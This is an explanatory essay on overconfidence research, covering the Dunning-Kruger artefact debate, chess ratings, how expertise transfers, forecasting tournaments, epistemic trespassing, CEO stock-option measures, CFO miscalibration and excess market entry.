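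Overconfidence is less consistent across tasks than this suggests. Other researchers asked 381 American baseball fans to predict the winners of ten games, solve ten pattern puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. The fans overestimated their weight-guessing scores by 3.6 points out of ten, but slightly underestimated their puzzle scores. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. When the researchers retested 138 of the fans ten months later, the correlations between each kind of overconfidence and its earlier value on the same task ranged from 0.17 to 0.46.

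Overprecision looked far more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 across tasks. But the researchers measured it by asking the fans how widely other participants' scores were spread, then comparing each answer with the true spread. The true spread on a task is the same for everyone, so the correlation shows only that people who guessed a wide spread on one task tended to do so on the others. On average, the fans guessed too wide a spread, which is the opposite of overprecision.

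People seem to differ consistently in how confident they say they are, but whether that confidence is excessive depends mostly on the task. An employer who sees a candidate overestimate her sales figures learns little about whether she will also overestimate her grasp of accounting.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overrated themselves the most. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning thought that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes, just as someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't tell when he has broken it.

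Critics soon pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if the unskilled had no such blindness. Suppose that people's actual and self-rated percentiles correlate at 0.3, and that both have an average of 50 and the same spread. The expected self-rating is then

50 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

People in the bottom quarter are at the 12.5th percentile on average, so they will place themselves near the 39th and overrate themselves by 26 points, even though they know as much about their own ability as everyone else does. The top quarter will underrate themselves by the same amount. The last column of the table adds 15 points to every self-rating, because people often think they are better than average.

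| Quarter | Actual percentile | Self-rating | Self-rating plus 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 39 | 54 |
| Second | 37.5 | 46 | 61 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54 | 69 |
| Top | 87.5 | 61 | 76 |

The last column closely resembles a typical Dunning-Kruger graph. On these assumptions, a special inability among low scorers to recognise their own poor performance would explain at most about eight points of the bottom quarter's overrating in the 1999 study. A different correlation or general boost would change that figure.

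Edward Nuhfer made the same case by simulating self-assessments with random numbers. According to McGill University, the psychologist Patrick McKnight had been teaching his students about the effect, but became convinced it was an artefact after reproducing Nuhfer's simulations.

The limits of the scale also contribute. Someone who gets every question wrong can't underestimate her score, and someone who gets every question right can't overestimate it, so even random errors make the lowest scorers overestimate and the highest scorers underestimate on average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

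### What is left after the correction

Some of the artefact comes from luck on the test, and researchers can remove that part by sorting people on a different measure of skill. Feld and colleagues asked economics students to estimate their exam results but grouped the students by their grades in earlier courses. Dunning reports in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022) that this weakened the effect but did not remove it.

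Dunning also argues that the misjudgements are real whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower in an exam had expected a B− on average. This is a good reason not to trust weak students' estimates of their own grades. But it isn't evidence that weak students have less insight than strong ones, because imperfect self-knowledge at every level would produce the same result.

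Another of his examples has a similar problem. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test, and only three of those realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves. If nearly all the students who passed also thought they had passed, the whole class may have had the same poor insight, and those who passed may just have happened to be right.

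Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that would appear only if less intelligent people had less insight into their own intelligence. Their self-ratings would be more scattered around the trend, and the line relating self-ratings to test scores would be flatter at the bottom than at the top. Among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and then solved pattern puzzles, the scatter was about the same at all levels and the line was essentially straight.

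This result depends on how the researchers converted self-ratings into IQ points. People marked one of 25 boxes running from low to high intelligence, and Gignac and Zajenkowski treated the boxes as equal steps from an IQ of 40 to an IQ of 160. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that box 20 then counts as an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. He thinks someone who marks box 20 is more likely to mean that she is cleverer than about 80% of people, an IQ of 112. The conversion would therefore exaggerate the errors of able people who rate themselves highly, and could hide larger errors among the less able. Hiller did not reanalyse the data and admits that he is guessing what people meant by their marks. His objection doesn't show that the less able had less insight, so the question remains open.

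More direct tests have given conflicting results. Jansen and colleagues gave logic and grammar quizzes to two samples of more than 3,500 people each. Dunning reports that the best-fitting model of people's errors was one in which poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right. But *Skill and self-knowledge* found that the effect came overwhelmingly from the performance scores, and that differences in how well people judged their own performance played almost no role.

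The case that low performers are especially blind to their own mistakes is strongest where people confidently apply a wrong rule. Dunning and colleagues asked people how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The answer is about £265. People who thought the money grows by £5 every year said £200 and felt sure of it, while people with no rule in mind were more aware that they didn't know.

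Binnendyk and Pennycook's data show a similar contrast. Participants in their first study took two six-question tests. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer, they got 2.8 right on average but thought they had got 4.4. On a numeracy test, they got 3.3 right and also estimated 3.3. The two tests were about equally hard, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Participants probably overestimated their scores on the first test because the wrong answers felt right.

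### Chess players who know their ratings

Tournament chess is a good place to test whether regular, accurate feedback stops people overrating themselves, because players have public ratings that change with their results. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had competed for nearly 19 years on average.

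Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence* describes how the players gave their current rating, estimated their true ability and predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. By the standard rating formula, someone 89 points stronger than an opponent should score about 6.3 out of ten, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The players were in effect claiming that they would comfortably win a match against someone with the same rating.

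Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top players were well calibrated. Some of that difference could be a statistical artefact caused by luck in the ratings. A player whose rating has dropped after a run of bad luck is right to think she is better than her rating. But other players' ratings will be too high because of good luck, so luck of this kind can't explain why players in general rated themselves 89 points too high.

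A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. Many more would probably have done so if the gap had arisen mainly because they were improving and their ratings had not yet caught up.

These results are hard for Moore and Healy's theory to explain, because it attributes overestimation to poor information and these players had excellent information. They apparently believed their results didn't reflect how good they were. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study in which chess and poker players predicted their tournament scores beforehand. They were also too optimistic, especially the weaker players.

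Chess ratings measure skill at chess, so we can't learn from the study whether intelligence would have made the players more realistic. But it does show that people can overrate themselves even when they have years of experience and a precise record of their results.

### Optimism about money

Chris Dawson, the economist who studied people's estimates of their own survival, has also examined whether more intelligent people are more realistic about money. Dolan (2023), in *Financial optimism linked to lower cognitive ability*, reports that he used a British survey of about 36,000 people that ran from 2009 to 2021. Each year, people said whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. Dawson compared their answers with how their household income then changed after inflation.

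Dawson found that people who did well on tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning were less likely to be extremely optimistic, and more likely to be realistic or pessimistic. This was also true among people with similar education. He argues that if less able people were simply worse at forecasting, they should make more errors of both optimism and pessimism. But he found that only errors of optimism were more common among them, so he suspects that people are naturally optimistic and that intelligence helps them to resist this tendency.

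That is possible, but Dawson's measure depends on people's actual incomes as well as their expectations. Suppose two people expect to be about as well off next year. One gets a promotion and the other loses some hours at work, so the first counts as a pessimist and the second as an optimist, although they made the same forecast. If more able people have better luck with their incomes, or work in more secure jobs, they will look less optimistic even when their expectations are no different. Dawson acknowledges the related problem that less able people's circumstances may make their finances harder to predict.

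## Does ability or expertise carry over to an unfamiliar field?

General ability carries over to an unfamiliar field, while expertise mostly doesn't. But ability helps mainly by letting people learn faster, so a clever newcomer still has a lot to learn before matching a veteran. People also find it hard to tell where their expertise ends.

### What experts have stored

In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. A master put about 16 pieces in the right place when the position came from a real game, compared with about four for a beginner. The master did hardly any better than the beginner when the pieces were placed at random. His advantage came from recognising arrangements he had met before, few of which appear on a random board, rather than from a better memory in general.

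Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that a strong player needs about ten years of serious play to acquire them. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts think in terms of a problem's deep structure rather than its surface features. In a study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, beginners sorted physics problems by whether they involved springs or ramps, while physicists sorted them by the law that solves them, such as conservation of energy. Being able to recognise which physical law applies does not help a physicist interpret a contract or an X-ray.

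### Ability and chess

Chess is a good test of how much general ability contributes to expertise, because it is purely intellectual and players have objective ratings. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies covering 1,779 people. The table shows how strongly fluid intelligence correlated with chess skill.

| Players | Correlation | Higher scorer is also the better player |
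|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 58% |
| Under 18 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Adults | 0.11 | 54% |
| Without a ranking | 0.32 | 60% |
| Ranked | 0.14 | 54% |

Chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with spatial ability (0.13), although chess looks like a spatial game.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson had argued that practice gradually lets people get round the limits of their general ability, so that ability stops mattering among experts. The weaker correlation among ranked players fits his theory, but it could have other causes. All the adults had rankings and most of the young people did not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players were also unusually alike in skill, with a standard deviation of 148 rating points, against 200 for the rating system as a whole. Correcting for this narrower range raises their correlation from 0.14 to about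 0.19, still well below 0.32.

In one small group of elite young players, the more intelligent ones tended to be weaker, with a correlation of −0.51. They had also practised less. A child probably needs more ability to reach the elite with little practice, so ability and practice can be negatively correlated within such a group even if both help.

Ability can still matter after people have practised a task. The link between intelligence and accuracy weakened during the forecasting tournament, but studies of ordinary jobs have found that ability predicts performance as well among experienced workers as among less experienced ones. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that the effect of experience depends on the task. A chess player can rely on familiar patterns, whereas a pianist sight-reading an unfamiliar piece must keep reading new notes.

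### How much does practice explain?

Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) presented the chess results as refuting theories that expertise comes from intensive training alone. The results do count against those theories, but fluid intelligence explained only 6% of the variation in chess skill, so practice could still explain much of the rest.

Ericsson and two colleagues made the best-known case for practice in 1993. They asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone. The best students reported an average of about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, good students about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers about 3,400. Ericsson thought the important kind was deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve particular weaknesses, with feedback and usually a teacher.

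In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues pooled the research on deliberate practice and found that such practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson replied that they had counted many activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. In 2019 Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study with stricter controls. The less accomplished players had again practised least, but the best had practised no more than the good ones.

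The studies of professions compare people who have all trained for years, so the low figure for professions doesn't show that a surgeon could do without training. Professional performance is also hard to measure. People remember their hours of practice imperfectly, which lowers the figures in every field. Even so, practice explains about four times as much of the variation in games as fluid intelligence explains in chess. Both sides in the dispute accept that nobody becomes an expert without long practice in the field itself.

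### Does training one skill improve others?

A chess master would have an advantage in law or medicine if practice at one demanding task improved the mind in general. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of children who received various kinds of training. Children who took chess lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher than other children on tests of mathematics, reading and general ability. For music lessons, the advantage was 0.16. Training in working memory (holding information in mind while using it) raised scores on similar memory tasks by 0.46, but on tests of other abilities by only 0.12.

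Even these small gains are doubtful. In many of the studies, the comparison group carried on as usual, so the trained children may have done better because they enjoyed something new and got extra attention from adults. When researchers gave the comparison group another new activity, the advantage of chess, music or memory training almost disappeared. Chess players score well on intelligence tests, averaging about 120 in the five studies that reported a full IQ score, but this could be entirely because clever people are more likely to take up chess.

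Broad education seems to improve general ability more than practising one skill does. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. They drew partly on reforms that forced some children to stay at school longer than others, so cleverer children choosing to stay doesn't explain all of the gain. But some of it may come from the reading, mathematics and other skills that schools teach and many tests use.

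### When experience can be trusted

Long experience doesn't always produce expertise, even within a field. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of experts, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when to trust an expert's intuition. It deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specific conditions.

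Fires usually meet both conditions. Klein tells of a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than it should have been, and the flames didn't respond to water. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. When Klein and two colleagues interviewed fire commanders, they found that commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

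This evidence is weaker because researchers like Klein often identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, and a respected commander may have a worse record than people think. But commanders do get quick feedback on their decisions, since they soon see whether a building stands or falls.

A stock picker has a much harder time learning. Anything useful that the public knows about a company should already be in its share price, so reliable cues are scarce. Suppose a stock picker has some real skill and beats the market with 52% of her picks. Chance alone would give 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n after n picks. Her lead reaches two standard errors only when

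0.02 = 2 × 0.5/√n

which gives 2,500 picks. If she makes 20 a year, she needs 125 years. A firefighter with a cue that correctly predicts a collapse 80% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, could establish as much after about a dozen cases.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes an investment firm that gave him eight years of results for 25 of its advisers. He calculated how well their rankings in one year matched their rankings in another, and the average correlation was 0.01. The firm had been paying bonuses based on these results, although the differences between advisers appeared to come from luck.

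In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients himself, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

People who are expert at one task can also lack skill at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap, because that depends on how well other investors have judged those prospects. Even a veteran fire commander has no experience of a skyscraper whose structural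 supports have lost their heat shielding.

### Political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades gathering more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than they would have by giving each answer a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past.

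Tetlock also found that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields. Those other experts were highly educated professionals, not the untrained newspaper readers described in Kahneman and Klein's summary of the result. Undergraduates, who had read only a short briefing, did clearly worse than the experts. So general knowledge of politics seemed to help, but more specialised knowledge added little.

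Tetlock found that experts who explained events with one big idea did especially badly on long-term questions in their own field. He called them hedgehogs and contrasted them with foxes, who drew on many ideas. Hedgehogs may use what they know to find more reasons why their big idea is right.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task given to Tetlock's experts was impossible, because large historical changes are too complex to forecast. As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. They may be right about events decades away, but later forecasting tournaments showed that many events less than a year away are predictable. The tournaments also gave forecasters regular scores, which Tetlock's experts had rarely had in their careers, so a lack of feedback may explain some of the experts' failure.

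### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters did well in the tournaments without being specialists. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that they came from fields such as law, pharmacy, photography and computer science, and that the questions covered too many topics for anyone to be an expert in all of them. They were roughly 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts on the same questions. Some of this lead may have come from how each group pooled its forecasts, since the analysts traded in an internal prediction market.

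Mellers and colleagues also tested whether the superforecasters' judgement extended to quite different tasks. In one, a patient has an 80% chance of having one disease and a 20% chance of having another, and a doctor can order one of two tests before treating the likelier disease:

| | Positive if the patient has the first disease | Positive if the patient has the second |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90% | 20% |
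| Test B | 10% | 90% |

Test B is slightly better, because it leads the doctor to the right treatment 90% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9), compared with 88% for test A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8). Test A is tempting because it will probably come back positive and confirm the likelier disease. Across the set of tasks, the superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students, and sometimes better. But they were more intelligent than the average forecaster, and the ordinary forecasters in the comparison had no training in probability, so the study can't show that forecasting practice itself carried over. The problems also needed no medical knowledge, whereas a real doctor has to know which diseases to consider.

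The most direct comparison between superforecasters and specialists comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 people from the two groups took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

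Specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but not on every subject. On four questions about AI progress, specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. If these were single forecasts on a yes-or-no question, the specialists' Brier score would be 1.14, better than the superforecasters' 1.63 but much worse than the 0.5 for answering 50%. These results fit the warning in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, that superforecasting skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others.

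On climate technology, the superforecasters' predictions were closer than the specialists'. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the typical superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the typical specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the typical superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the typical specialist 600,000.

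In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have known more about AI, but specialists may also expect fast progress because they chose a field they thought would advance, or because they hear mostly from colleagues who think it will. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because there were so few questions and several AI benchmarks were likely to rise together.

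Specialists and superforecasters both scored far above educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between specialists and superforecasters.

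Specialists are therefore most likely to add accuracy where the field has reliable cues and quick feedback, as in firefighting or nursing, or where they know something a careful outsider can't easily look up. On a public question about the next few years, a good generalist can read what specialists have written and combine it with how often similar things have happened. Because the generalist relies on that work, specialists are still needed even when the two are equally accurate.

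### Feeling like an expert

People who feel they know a subject often claim to know things about it that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated how much they knew about personal finance in general and about 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who rated their general knowledge highly claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

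*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers warned 49 people that some terms on a list were fake. Those who saw themselves as experts were still more likely to claim to know the fake terms, which suggests they weren't just showing off. In another experiment, the researchers gave people an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed more familiarity with American places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned the quizzes at random, the feeling of expertise must have caused at least some of the false claims.

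The research reported by Fradera (2015) in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* mainly showed overclaiming in people who thought they were experts, though Fradera describes it as a weakness of experts. *Does Expertise Protect against Overclaiming False Knowledge?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, pooled 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more about a subject were somewhat less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. The risk of overclaiming is greatest for someone whose confidence exceeds their knowledge, as an expert's may after moving to a neighbouring field.

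Some professions seem better at recognising the limits of their expertise. In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to judge matters outside their competence. They get clear feedback, suffer directly for their mistakes and know who the real specialists are. Kahneman was thinking instead of finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, so they may carry their confidence in the short-term judgements over to the long-term ones.

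### Trespassing experts

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts judging questions in a field where they lack expertise. In his 2019 paper of that name, he gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical trials failed to find the benefit, Pauling accused the medical establishment of careless science.

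Ballantyne argues that trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their own field, should usually be much less confident. They may lack the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Their skills sometimes do apply to the new field, as when a statistician finds a real mistake in a medical trial. But they need a good reason to think their skills apply, and people who don't know a field are badly placed to see what they are missing. Avoiding other fields isn't practical, because many important questions span several of them. Whether to close schools in an epidemic, for example, depends on medicine, education and economics. Ballantyne therefore recommends working with people from the other fields.

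Outsiders sometimes solve problems that insiders could not. The physicist Luis Alvarez helped to develop the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, although he worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with a prize for a solution. People were more likely to win if the problem was further from their own field.

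This is good evidence that outsiders can have useful ideas, but it doesn't show that their judgement is reliable. More than 12,000 scientists took an interest in these problems, and most of them didn't win. The companies could invite so many outsiders because their own specialists could check which solutions worked.

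## What does overconfidence in leaders do to organisations?

Overconfident chief executives buy other companies more often than their peers, and investors view their deals less favourably. Their own companies also seem to be more innovative. But chief executives rarely take tests of overconfidence, so researchers mostly infer it from how the executives handle their own money.

### Judging confidence from stock options

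The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate devised the best-known method for measuring overconfidence in chief executives. Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If that price was $50 and the shares now trade at $100, the executive can buy at $50 and immediately sell for $100. The executive can typically use an option after four or five years, and it expires after ten.

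An outside investor with such an option is better off waiting, because the shares might rise further. But chief executives can't sell their options or bet against their own company's shares, and their pay and reputation already depend on the company. Once the shares have risen far enough, a cautious executive should therefore exercise the options and put the money elsewhere. An executive who still holds them after that probably expects the shares to keep rising.

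*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) applied this idea to 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, using three measures that each needed different data.

| Measure | An executive counts as overconfident if he | Executives who did |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | at least twice kept all of an option grant past its fifth year, with the shares more than 67% above the option price | 58 of 113 |
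| Longholder | ever kept an option until its last year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | bought company shares in more years than he sold them, over his first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

The 67% threshold comes from a model based on assumptions about how much executives dislike risk and how much of their wealth is in company shares. The exact figure matters little, because the results were the same for thresholds from 50% to 150%. The weak correlations between the measures are a bigger worry. Longholder and Holder 67 correlated at 0.25, and Net Buyer and Holder 67 at only 0.06, so the three can't all be good measures of one trait.

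All three are meant to detect executives who overestimate what the company will achieve under their own management. They would not detect overprecision. Someone who is too sure of next year's share price sees little chance of a big rise, and so has less reason to hold on to an option.

### Investment

Malmendier and Tate's model shows what overestimation should do to investment. Ignoring interest, a company should keep investing until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Suppose that investing I million dollars brings back 20√I million. The last million then brings back 10/√I million, which falls to one when I is 100. An executive who overestimates returns by a fraction Δ will stop only when

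(1 + Δ) × 10/√I = 1

so he invests 100 × (1 + Δ)² million.

| Returns overestimated by | Investment ($m) | Profit he expects ($m) | Actual profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 121 | 121 | 99 |
| 50% | 225 | 225 | 75 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 0 |

In this example, a little overconfidence barely reduces profit, because the first few extra projects nearly cover their costs, but a lot of overconfidence eliminates the profit.

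The executive can invest this much only if the company has the cash or can borrow it safely. Otherwise it has to sell new shares, which he will think are underpriced. Say the market values his company at $100 million and he thinks it is worth $125 million. To raise $20 million, he must give the new shareholders a sixth of a company that he believes will be worth $145 million, or about $24 million. He may prefer to drop the project. His investment will therefore rise and fall with the company's cash, while a realistic executive's would not.

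Malmendier and Tate found roughly that. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies run by Holder 67 executives invested about 23 cents more than companies run by the others. Using the Longholder measure, the difference was significant only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, where it was about 50 cents.

These results fit the model but don't show directly that anyone invested too much. Economists already disagreed about why investment follows cash flow. In a variant of the model, an executive who overrates the company's existing business more than its new projects will invest too little.

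### Acquisitions

Acquisitions give a more direct test, because share prices show how investors judge a deal as soon as it is announced. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) found that Longholder executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in the job, compared with 11% for other executives. Longholders' odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 65% higher. Over the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if the executive was a Longholder, and by 0.12% otherwise.

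Longholders made up about a tenth of the executives, but Malmendier and Tate estimate that they accounted for 44% of the money buyers' shareholders lost in the three days around bids. Dollar totals depend heavily on a few very large companies, and a three-day price change is only an early estimate of how a merger will turn out.

Some companies may make more acquisitions than others, whoever runs them, so Malmendier and Tate also compared executives within the same company. Colgate-Palmolive made no acquisitions in four years under Keith Crane, who never held an option until its last year. Reuben Mark, who took over in 1984 and held some of his options that long, made four acquisitions in eleven years. Across the sample, executives who held an option until its last year still made acquisitions more often than other executives at the same company.

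### Other reasons to hold an option

The returns don't seem to support the most obvious alternative explanation, which is that these executives had good news the market hadn't heard. An executive with such news should keep his options, and he might also have good reason to expand. But keeping the options should then have earned more than selling them. In the investment study, holding options past the 67% threshold beat selling them and buying an index of large American companies only 46% of the time.

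Malmendier and Tate also separated the executives who had lost money by waiting from those who had gained. The link between cash and investment was just as strong among the losers. In the acquisitions study, only the losers were significantly more likely than other executives to make acquisitions, though the difference between losers and winners could have been due to chance. This test is imperfect because someone with good information can still be unlucky, but it is hard to explain both findings by inside information.

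A taste for risk would explain why executives held their options, but not why investors disliked their deals or why these executives avoided paying for them with shares. A wish to delay tax would also explain keeping an option but not buying another company. Inertia might explain why some executives held their options, but more than two-thirds of the Longholders had made other trades in company shares or options in the two years before the option expired.

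As a further check, Malmendier and Tate searched the business press for articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" and compared them with articles that used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". Executives whom the press called confident were more likely to hold their options too long, and this measure also supported the main results on acquisitions.

They also considered that these executives might just be less competent, but replied that the executives' mistakes were all consistent with expecting too much. *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, by Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, has since weakened that argument. It compared the Longholder measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities, and found that Longholders had lower general ability (a rating drawn from the assessments, not from scores on mental tests). Investment also followed cash more closely at companies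 run by less able executives. So part of the apparent effect of overconfidence may be the effect of lower ability, and the option data alone can't separate the two.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Researchers can measure overprecision more directly by asking for forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior finance executives over ten years. For each forecast, the executive gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the return, but only 36% of the ranges did.

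If returns follow a bell curve and the executives centred their ranges correctly, a range must extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle to contain the outcome 80% of the time. A range that contains the outcome 36% of the time extends only 0.47. The executives would have needed ranges about 2.7 times as wide.

The 13,000 forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear, because everyone surveyed at the same time was forecasting the same market. One crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, and the survey period included the financial crisis. But *Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill textbook note on the survey, reports that executives also underestimated how much returns could vary in the calmer years. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market were similarly overprecise about their own companies.

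*The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, found that finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges after a return fell outside them, but not by enough. This is consistent with overconfidence, since people who trust their beliefs too much also give too little weight to evidence against them.

Companies with overprecise finance executives invested more and borrowed more. The borrowing makes sense, because someone who sees little risk in next year's profits will think the company can safely carry more debt. But the survey can't show which came first, because aggressive companies may prefer to hire people who sound sure.

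### Too many competitors

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo brought the decision to start a business into the laboratory. In each round of their experiment, a group of people decided at the same moment whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and people who stayed out neither won nor lost. If c is the number of winners and E the number of entrants, the entrants together earned

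50 − 10 × (E − c)

dollars. With room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group and eleven would lose $20.

The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill, such as quiz performance, in others. More people entered when it depended on skill. They also predicted how many others would enter, and many of them expected the average entrant to lose money. So they had considered the competition but thought they would beat it.

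The excess was greatest in groups recruited by an advertisement that said people could earn money by being good at trivia. Camerer and Lovallo thought the volunteers had forgotten that everyone else had answered the same advertisement. If only the best 40% of the public volunteer, someone who is better at trivia than 80% of the public will beat only half of the people in the room. A restaurant owner who knows she cooks better than most people makes the same mistake if she forgets that other restaurant owners also cook better than most people.

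The experiment has not replicated well. Most of the original groups were all male, and when Danková and Servátka (2018) included women in every session, in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, they reproduced the main result only partially. Contrary to the original finding, people who had chosen to take part in a contest of skill entered less often. In a later version of the study, which added a second experiment, overconfidence no longer explained entry.

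Grieco and Hogarth question this explanation. They argue from their own experiment that people like betting on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overrate themselves. In experiments by Don Moore and Daylian Cain, too many people entered easy contests, where people tend to overestimate how they rank against others, and too few entered hard ones.

Renerte, Hausfeld and Twardawski (2020) also found a difference between skill and chance when they simulated company boards in a laboratory. Boards with more overconfident members, and boards with more men, invested too much when they thought performing well could improve their chances of success. The effect was much weaker when the chances were fixed.

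### Overoptimism without an overconfident person

Founders of real companies are optimistic. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs that Arnold Cooper and two colleagues reported in 1988, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had that good a chance. But most people who judged their business idea's chances to be poor never started the business, so they weren't in the survey. Even if everyone's estimates were right on average, those who went ahead would tend to be the ones who had guessed too high.

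The same thing happens when a company picks the best-looking of ten projects. Suppose each is worth $100 million, and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The chance that all ten errors are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that one is. The largest error therefore averages 1.54 standard deviations, or about $31 million. On average, the chosen project will look as if it is worth $131 million and turn out to be worth $31 million less.

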